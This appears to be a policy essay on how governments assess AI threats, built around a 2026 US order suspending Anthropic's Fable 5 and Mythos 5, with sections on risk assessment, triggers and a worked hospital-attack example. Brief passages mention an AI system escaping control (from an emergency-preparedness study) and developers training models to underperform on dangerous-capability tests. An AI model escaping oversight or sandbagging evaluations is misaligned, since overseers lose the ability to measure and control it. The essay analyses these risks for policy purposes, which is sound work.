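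Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

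Officials gave two reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. With the company and the press, officials focused on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Neither reason explains the whole order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick restricted every foreign national using a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, and didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards would be a reason to withdraw Fable 5, but not Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to trusted partners.

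### What Anthropic and the security experts disputed

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It described the findings it had seen as minor and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading AI companies. After reviewing Amazon's report with the government, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results.

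If that is right, the order had an e close to zero, because an attacker could have switched to another model and lost nothing. Even a very large L would not have justified it. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its products back. The tests also covered only the weakness in Amazon's report, so they can't rule out more serious weaknesses nobody had found or other evidence the government kept secret.

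Many security specialists took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. By 14 June, more than 80 people had signed, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatures two days later. The signatories feared that the order would weaken the country's defences by discouraging American companies from building AI that finds and fixes flaws. They were well qualified to judge the flaws that Anthropic had described, but they couldn't assess any evidence they hadn't seen.

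A rough calculation from the rate that Fasano and colleagues reported for Mythos Preview suggests that two weeks without such a model would delay the discovery of about 900 flaws. The true figure was probably much smaller, since Anthropic's other models stayed available. The order was meant to reduce the danger, but it also cut off the UK AI Security Institute, which interrupted some of the tests governments use to judge how dangerous the models are.

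### The government's defence

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a grave weakness in the model, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused their request to fix it or withdraw the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) quotes a senior White House official calling the order "a last resort after begging them for hours".

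A source close to Anthropic gave Fox Business a different account, saying in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. In *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (2026), Uren blamed both sides, arguing that the government had no proper process and that Anthropic should simply have agreed to review its safeguards.

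The order is easier to defend as a precaution than as a response to the particular flaws described in Amazon's report. The model could find and exploit flaws better than almost any human expert, and only its safeguards kept that ability from the public. Once researchers had found one way round the safeguards, officials had reason to suspect that there were others. On this view, a short shutdown to allow time to check was reasonable because Anthropic could restore the service later but nobody could undo an attack on a hospital, provided that officials had some evidence that the weakness could lead to a serious attack.

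That evidence is still not public. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether other available models had the same abilities and what would persuade him to lift the restrictions.

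S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told another group of representatives that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When they asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. But Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model, but outsiders can't tell without CAISI's own report.

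### How the order ended

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he removed the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The German broadcaster DW and the Atlantic Council rely on Lutnick's letter for these terms. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The two sides negotiated in private and published no general criteria, so other developers can't tell from the agreement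 what would lead to a similar order. The Atlantic Council and others have since proposed reforms.

### Which parts fit the theory

The order matches some parts of securitisation theory much better than others.

| Part of the theory | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to survival | Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, and Sacks spoke of a "cyber weapon" | These are serious dangers, but neither amounts to a claim that the country might not survive |
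| Urgency | The order took effect at once | Officials say they first spent hours asking the company to cooperate |
| An audience that accepts the claim | Anthropic obeyed | It faced criminal and civil penalties, and many experts and politicians objected |
| Exceptional measures | The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it did so without an interagency review | Congress passed the underlying law in 2018, and Kessler said that such letters don't require a review |

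The exceptional measure is the clearest match, though even that is a matter of degree. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends private letters of this type about computer chips for China. However, an order covering every foreign national in the world had no precedent.

The audience is the part of the Copenhagen School's account that fits this case least well. In that account, a speaker persuades an audience and then acts, but here the government acted first, through a confidential letter, and defended itself in public afterwards. It didn't need to persuade Congress or the public, so the only audience that mattered may have been a few officials whose discussions remain secret. Bigo's work on the routines of security agencies probably describes this better than a theory built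 around speeches.

Anthropic had also helped create the alarm. It had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and held an earlier version back from general release. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government should be able to block models with unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. When a company warns a government that its product could be dangerous, it can't control how the government responds.

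Other explanations fit the same facts. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, so officials may have wanted to punish the company. They may instead have had a real concern but no suitable law for addressing it. Just Security suggests that, without broader AI safety rules, private orders to single companies may be the department's only tool. A gap in the law would then explain the order without anyone having exaggerated the threat.

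### What one case can prove

The case shows that the US government could remove a widely used AI model worldwide within hours without publishing its evidence. The evidence may have been weak, but officials also keep strong evidence secret to protect sources and avoid helping hackers. Suppose a reader initially thinks strong and weak evidence are equally likely, and expects officials to keep strong evidence secret 70% of the time and weak evidence 95% of the time. Their silence then lowers the probability that the evidence was strong only from 50% to 42%.

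The quick reversal is just as ambiguous. Officials would have lifted the order if the new filter had removed a real danger, but also if they had realised the danger was small and wanted to back down without embarrassment.

The case also doesn't show how often such things happen, since people study it because it was so unusual. That same summer, the administration evidently handled a similar concern about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a request instead of an order. To explain the difference, researchers would need the evidence on both models, as well as cases where officials were worried but did nothing.

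### Signs of securitisation

When a warning comes with a proposed measure, an assessor can look for the following signs. They are reasons to examine the measure more closely, but they do not show that the threat is false. Secrecy and haste are poor signs on their own because real emergencies also produce them.

- The speaker describes what the country could lose but gives no probability, or gives one that nobody can trace to evidence.
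- The claim has become stronger as people repeated it, as Warner's did. The assessor should go back to the first person who saw the evidence and ask what conditions applied.
- The measure covers much more than the stated danger. Lutnick's letter named the military intelligence services of certain countries, but the order applied to a Canadian nurse using Fable 5 to plan a holiday.
- Officials give one reason in the legal document and another in public.
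- A similar danger from another company or country gets milder treatment, and nobody can point to a technical difference that explains it.
- Officials drop a check that they would normally carry out, although it would take less time than the measure needs to work.
- People who ask for evidence hear that they are naive or disloyal, or that asking is itself dangerous.
- Nobody can name a test result or an event that would end the measure. If officials can't describe what would make them feel safe, the assessor should suspect that the measure no longer depends on the evidence.

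## Separating scenarios from assessment, and matching the response to the evidence

These warning signs are more likely to appear when the same people imagine a threat, judge how likely it is and choose the response. Someone who has spent months writing a blackout scenario will find it hard to judge the blackout unlikely, and someone who wants new government powers has a reason to judge it likely. A government can reduce both problems by giving the three tasks to different people.

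### Three tasks

One team thinks of attacks that nobody has prepared for, so it doesn't have to show that a scenario is likely, and nobody should blame it if most of its scenarios never happen. A second team breaks a scenario into claims, checks them against the evidence and estimates p, L and e. Officials, usually ministers, then decide what to do by weighing the estimates against cost, civil liberties and other uses of the money, and they answer to parliament for the result.

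Writing scenarios and assessing them call for different habits. People who are afraid of being wrong will not think of strange attacks, and those who enjoy imagining such attacks will probably overrate them. A small government may not have enough specialists for two teams, but it can still write the scenario and the assessment as separate documents and have a different person sign each.

### The 1983 report on risk assessment

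Chemical regulators faced this problem long before AI. By the early 1980s critics were disputing American decisions on many substances, including saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and Congress asked for a study of how agencies assessed such dangers. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book. It distinguishes risk assessment, which estimates the harm, from risk management, which chooses what to do about it.

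The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* lists the four steps of an assessment. Scientists find out whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm changes with the dose, and how much of the substance people are exposed to. They then combine the answers into a description of the risk. D. Warner North, a member of the committee, recalls in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the committee also wanted agencies to publish each assessment before the decision and have outside scientists review it. An agency can't easily change a published assessment to suit its decision.

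The committee recommended no radical reorganisation, such as moving assessors and managers into separate organisations, because the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganising agencies would not fix. Reorganising would not fix missing data on speculative AI threats either. An independent team is less likely to exaggerate them, but it can't produce a base rate for an attack that has never happened.

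*The Red Book* (2003), a later reassessment, is harsher, arguing that this kind of risk assessment often fails when data are limited and gives nobody an incentive to produce more. If regulators treat an untested chemical as harmless, its maker gains by not testing it. An AI developer would have the same incentive if a government treated missing test results as evidence of safety.

### Values and the wrong question

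Some critics doubt that anyone can keep values out of an assessment. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to someone else, so they don't need to accept or reject anything.

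Jeffrey's reply is a good argument for separating assessment from decision, but analysts still have to make some value judgements about what to count. For example, they must decide whether it is an attack if an AI agent locks a hospital's computers for an hour and nobody dies, and whether L should include patients' loss of trust in the hospital.

A 1996 National Research Council report, *Understanding Risk*, accepted much of this criticism. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, the report recommended that the description of a risk start from the decision at hand and cover harms that matter to the people affected, including harm to their livelihoods and values. One practical answer is for assessors to agree with decision-makers on what counts as harm before they begin, as *Problem Formulation for Off-Target Effects of Externally Applied Double-Stranded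 RNA-Based Products*, a paper on a new kind of pesticide, advises. The value judgement is then in the open, and the people who made it are accountable for it.

Separating assessors too strictly from decision-makers also causes problems. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008) calls the idea that assessors should know nothing about the decision a misinterpretation of the 1983 report. Assessors who don't know the options may answer the wrong question, and they can't tell when they have done enough. The 2008 report recommends that officials first list their options for dealing with a possible danger, including doing nothing, and then ask how each would change the risk.

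Suppose a minister asks how likely an AI attack on hospitals is. Analysts could spend a year on the answer and still not help the minister choose between replacing old software in hospitals and restricting an AI model. If they know these are the options, they can compare them directly, perhaps without a precise probability.

The one barrier the committee kept was that officials' preferences must not influence the calculations. Ministers can therefore choose the questions, but they can't dictate the answers. They could still rig the result by leaving out an option they dislike, so someone outside the minister's office should be able to add options.

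### Keeping the tasks apart on paper

Readers need to know whether a document presents scenarios or an assessment. GO-Science labels its 2026 scenarios well, with "This is not a statement of policy" under the title and an explanation in the foreword that the scenarios are not predictions. But the summary also lists "key findings" that GO-Science drew from research, expert consultation and the scenarios together. One is that AI systems will likely operate even more autonomously by 2030. This forecast is probably correct, but it would be better in a separate assessment, because readers can't tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from the imagined futures.

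Analysts can record the source of each claim in an assessment and whether the claim is a measurement, a report, an opinion or an assumption. Sources matter because much of the evidence comes from interested parties. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments to US agencies on proposed AI rules, distinguishes issue advocates, whose evidence narrows the options towards a policy they favour, from honest brokers, whose evidence widens the options. It also describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control of a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. A list of sources would show if, for example, eight of an assessment's ten claims came from one developer.

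The assessors should also control the wording of their key judgements. A minister's office can reasonably ask them to make a sentence clearer, but not more alarming or more reassuring.

A challenge team can then argue against the draft. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing view. Such units may work less well than people hope. In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than one told to play devil's advocate. A challenge team on AI should therefore include people who actually disagree with the draft, both sceptics and people who think it understates the threat.

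If the disagreement survives, the government should publish it. In the secret American intelligence estimate on Iraq in October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence didn't show a comprehensive effort to build nuclear weapons. The public version omitted this objection, so citizens and most journalists didn't know that one agency doubted the nuclear claim.

The last safeguard is to record the reason each time a scenario moves into assessment. *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* recommends turning stories about harm into testable hypotheses. For an AI threat, the record could state the hypothesis, the new evidence that made it worth testing and the decision that depends on it. Without a record, a scenario may enter the assessment only because a minister found it memorable in an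 exercise.

### Sharing the facts before a crisis

AI companies and intelligence agencies each hold only some of the facts needed to assess a threat. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the US government and Anthropic had no shared set of facts in June 2026, when the government forced the company to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. She compares the result to a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they played.

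Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a permanent AI threat fusion centre. Government and company staff with security clearances would share secret intelligence there, test models against it, and write joint assessments. She would start with biological threats, because government and companies already have ways to share information about hacking but almost none for biology.

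Export rules are part of the problem because they may make it illegal for a company to share the details when its tests reveal something useful for making weapons. Saying nothing is therefore safer for the company. Hersman wants legal protection for companies that share in good faith. She would also bar the government from using what they share to punish them, and would exclude logs that identify users from the shared material.

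The bar on punishment would probably make companies more open, but it could also mean that government staff know a model is dangerous and the regulator can't use the information. Companies would also help govern the centre, which could give them influence over assessments of their own products. A sensible compromise might be to protect companies from fines based on their reports but let the centre warn the officials who decide on safeguards.

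Experience with other fusion centres is mixed and shows that putting people in the same building doesn't guarantee useful intelligence. Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from across the federal government. The United States also set up dozens of state and local fusion centres after 2001. In 2012, a Senate subcommittee reviewed 13 months of their reporting, found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat, and described much of the work as shoddy.

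Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, start from emergencies instead of institutions. They write a plausible scenario, ask how the government would detect it and respond, and look for gaps. Their three scenarios are an AI system that escapes control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. In the first, worried company employees might have warned the government but didn't know whom to contact. That gap exists whether or not the rest of the scenario is likely, and a hotline with trained staff would be a cheap way to fill it. Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular interviews with company employees, government auditors inside the companies, emergency drills, and a unit that forecasts dangerous capabilities.

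The scenario method is good at finding gaps but can't rank them. Wasil and colleagues deliberately focus on whether scenarios are plausible, not how likely they are, so a government that can afford only three of their ten recommendations would need a separate assessment to choose among them.

### What governments have adopted

Governments have so far adopted some of these ideas, mostly the less demanding ones. The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023, which works with companies and universities to protect the AI in national security systems (*The Next Wave*, 2025). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed officials from the US cyber agency CISA and the testing centre CAISI about Mythos while only selected partners could use it. These contacts are useful, but neither is the permanent, classified exchange that Hersman wants.

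A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 went further. According to Hersman, it gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with companies for sharing threat intelligence, testing models together, vetting staff and protecting data centres. It did not specifically order a centre like hers, and she considers it too focused on hacking and too reliant on temporary arrangements. The order against Anthropic came a week later, too soon for any such partnership to have helped much.

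California's law on the most advanced AI requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects employees who raise concerns, which would help with the problem in the first scenario by Wasil and colleagues. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counts similar laws in New York and Illinois, but complained in July 2026 that no law yet required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Officials may therefore learn about a danger but have no ordinary power to deal with it.

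### The dispute over acting before proof

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. They want research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

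Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence favours delay, and that the standard should depend on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits food companies. Process regulation limits how they do it, and its equivalent in the food industry is a requirement to print nutrition facts. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label produces evidence.

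One paper lists 15 process measures, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders and reports of serious incidents. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the UK only one, a government AI institute.

Developers may object that this is a slippery slope, because the information could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded people, which is how evidence should work. Their claim that the risk of some unnecessary paperwork is practically negligible is less convincing. That may be true of a register, but an outside assessment can delay a product for months. The process rule also becomes a substantive one if officials can block the release until they like the result.

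The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency, early-warning tests and "predefined red lines", and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing a ban. The harder disagreement is over threats for which the evidence may not come in time. Transformer pointed out in 2024 that, ideally, nobody will ever have real-world evidence of an AI catastrophe.

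Timing makes this worse, because much of the dispute about evidence is about how long a government has to collect it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed starting with transparency laws and using what they reveal to write stronger ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that he also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, which is too soon for two rounds of legislation. This is a strong objection to Amodei, but not to someone who expects slower progress. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) warned in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* that while experts argue, policy may stall, or the loudest voices, often from industry, may shape it.

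Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose a policy that depends less on who is right. They take AI's potential seriously and expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping the models away from attackers or on training them to behave well. They favour many kinds of defence but would focus on resilience, which they consider the most neglected. In the rule for action, resilience lowers L whichever model the attacker uses.

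The position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens summarises the earlier essay's policy advice as reducing uncertainty, building resilience and avoiding drastic measures that would backfire if AI turned out to be a normal technology. She thinks that essay understates how much AI could change human life.

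Resilience works very well against ransomware, because a hospital with backups can recover. It is much less effective against an engineered epidemic, because deaths can't be reversed, and against any attack that comes before the defences are ready. Many hospitals also haven't replaced old software, even though they have known for years that they should. A government that chooses resilience therefore still has to fund the work and check that it gets done.

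### Tools for a proportionate response

A government that can't settle these disputes can still choose measures that will do little damage if its assessment is wrong. The easiest to justify are those that help in every scenario. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges organisations to fix the flaws that AI models have revealed and strengthen their defences within months, which would also stop many attackers who don't use AI. People with opposing forecasts can also agree on some rules. Kapoor et al. (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with people who expect superintelligence soon, and both sides supported transparency, independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. Even measures that help in every scenario cost money, though, and a long enough list of them would use up any budget.

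A trigger is an observable result, fixed in advance, that starts or ends a policy measure. Triggers are for measures that are worthwhile only if the threat grows. Policymakers should specify who measures the result, what level counts and what happens next. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a "blueprint" that matches possible developments, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to responses. A sceptic and a worried expert can both accept such a plan without agreeing on how likely the threat is, because if the sceptic is right, the measures will never start.

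Reversible steps limit the damage from a false alarm. Anthropic gave Mythos to Microsoft, Google and other partners first, and could widen access later. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, which is a reason to be more careful about publishing weights than about most other releases. Restrictions can also be hard to undo in practice. A company may lose customers for good during a two-month ban, and an agency that gets used to a new power may not want to give it up.

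An expiry date is supposed to keep a measure from outlasting its justification, but it doesn't always work. In 2001 Congress gave 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it repeatedly renewed the other two, which lapsed in 2020. An expiry date works better if the measure ends automatically unless the assessors report, with current evidence, that the trigger still applies.

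### One threat from scenario to response

An invented case shows how the parts fit together. The imagination team describes a criminal group whose AI agents break into twenty hospitals in one night, through remote-access software that they all use, and lock the patient records. The assessors list the main claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Many hospitals use the same software | Inspections of 40 hospitals | Measurement |
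| An AI agent can break in through it | Success on a practice network without defenders | Measurement under easy conditions |
| A group wants to attack twenty hospitals at once | None, since known groups attacked one at a time | Assumption |
| Hospitals can't work on paper for long | Drills at three hospitals | Small sample |

The written reason for assessing this scenario is that there is now evidence for its first two claims and the government could do something about the software. Before the practice test, the scenario would have stayed with the imagination team. The assessors put the chance of such an attack in the next year at 2% and the loss at £1 billion.

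Officials then arrange their options as a ladder. The first threshold in the table is for each measure on its own, and the second is for the same measure when added to those already in place.

| Step | Yearly cost | Loss averted | Threshold alone | Threshold after earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: test new models and collect reports of attacks | £1 million | None directly | None | None |
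| Hardening: replace the software and practise working on paper | £5 million | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Limited release: give new models with this skill only to trusted defenders for the first 60 days | £15 million | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Restriction: keep such models from the public all year | £120 million | 60% | 20% | 70% |

Cheap defences make drastic measures harder to justify because they leave less loss to avert. Hardening halves the loss to £500 million. Limited release can then avert only £150 million, so it is worthwhile only if the attack is at least 10% likely, up from 5% without hardening. Replacing limited release with restriction would cost an extra £105 million and avert another £150 million, which is worthwhile only if the attack is at least 70% likely.

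At 2%, the government should pay only for hardening. Suppose a new model then breaks into a practice network with human defenders, and the assessors think this result is three times as likely if the attack is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 2:98 to 6:98, and the probability to about 6%. That is still below 10%, so models stay on normal release.

Next, police stop a gang that was using AI agents to attack three hospitals. If this is ten times as likely in a world where the attack is coming as in one where it isn't, and is independent of the test result, the odds rise to 60:98 and the probability to 38%. Limited release begins, but restriction is still not justified.

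New evidence can also justify scaling back the response. Investigators might discover that the gang had bought its passwords from a hospital employee and used AI only to write the ransom notes. The case would then no longer count as evidence of AI break-ins, so the probability would return to 6% and limited release would end.

Officials might instead find that the gang's agents ran on an open-weight model that anyone can download. The probability would stay at 38% or go up, but limits on new closed models would prevent almost no harm, so officials should drop limited release and spend more on hardening. Stronger evidence of a threat can be a reason for fewer restrictions if it shows that the restrictions won't work.

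The ladder also shows when to wait. Suppose the next important result is two months away. If the yearly probability of an attack is 6%, the chance of one before then is about 1%. Waiting without limited release would therefore cost an expected £1.5 million, which is less than the £2.5 million cost of limiting release for two months. At a yearly probability of 38%, the expected cost of waiting rises to about £9.5 million, so the government should limit release now and investigate in the meantime.

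All these figures are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If the attack would cost £5 billion instead of £1 billion, the threshold for restriction would fall from 70% to 14%, and the police case would justify restriction. An official who wanted the restriction could justify it just by choosing a more frightening scenario. The assessors therefore need to check the estimate of L as carefully as the probability.

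### Gaming the triggers

Once a test result has consequences, people have a reason to influence it. A developer could test its model half-heartedly, train it to do badly on the test, or release it just below the threshold. A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years.

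In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous level in its framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from the following week that the company had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models reach such levels. Bilge works for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and OpenAI may have given the work to other staff. But a threshold for triggering restrictions is of little use if the company it restrains can reorganise the people who measure whether it has been reached.

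Outside testers, unpublished test tasks and more than one kind of evidence would help, since a developer can influence its own test scores but not police reports. Governments also need to decide whether a model crosses the threshold when its developer "can't rule out" danger. Counting these cases would stop developers from avoiding the threshold by testing badly, but every advanced model may eventually cross it because the tests have become too easy. A reasonable rule would let uncertainty alone justify limiting a model's release for a short time, with a deadline for better tests, and require positive evidence of danger to keep the limits in place for longer.

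Officials can also choose triggers that produce the outcome they already want. A government that doesn't want to act can choose one that is almost impossible to meet, such as a confirmed attack that kills a thousand people, while an agency that wants more power can choose one that current models already meet. Publishing the trigger with the assessors' comments makes both tactics easier to spot.

### Triggers that come too late

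A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose testers examine models every three months and need a month to report, and ministers take two months to act. Up to six months can pass between a model reaching the trigger and the measure starting. If the length of hacking task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, it will grow 2.4-fold in that time. The trigger should therefore be no higher than about 40% of the task length that officials consider dangerous, and lower if the measure takes months to work.

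An earlier trigger produces more false alarms, which is acceptable for a drill or a 60-day limited release but not for a year-long ban. Governments can also shorten the delay by passing the necessary law and practising the response beforehand, as Wasil and colleagues recommend. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes that an AI risks council send a weekly assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more tests or start an emergency response. Weekly reports would cut months from the delay in the example, whereas a council that met only to talk wouldn't help. An official with that much power would need close supervision by Congress.

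Some attacks would give no warning that could set off a trigger. A state might steal a model and use it secretly, or a skilled person might work alone with an open-weight model on a home computer. Before such an attack, test scores could stay flat and incident records could stay empty. Governments can prepare for these attacks only with measures that don't wait for a trigger, such as backups, replacement of old software and regular practice at working without computers.
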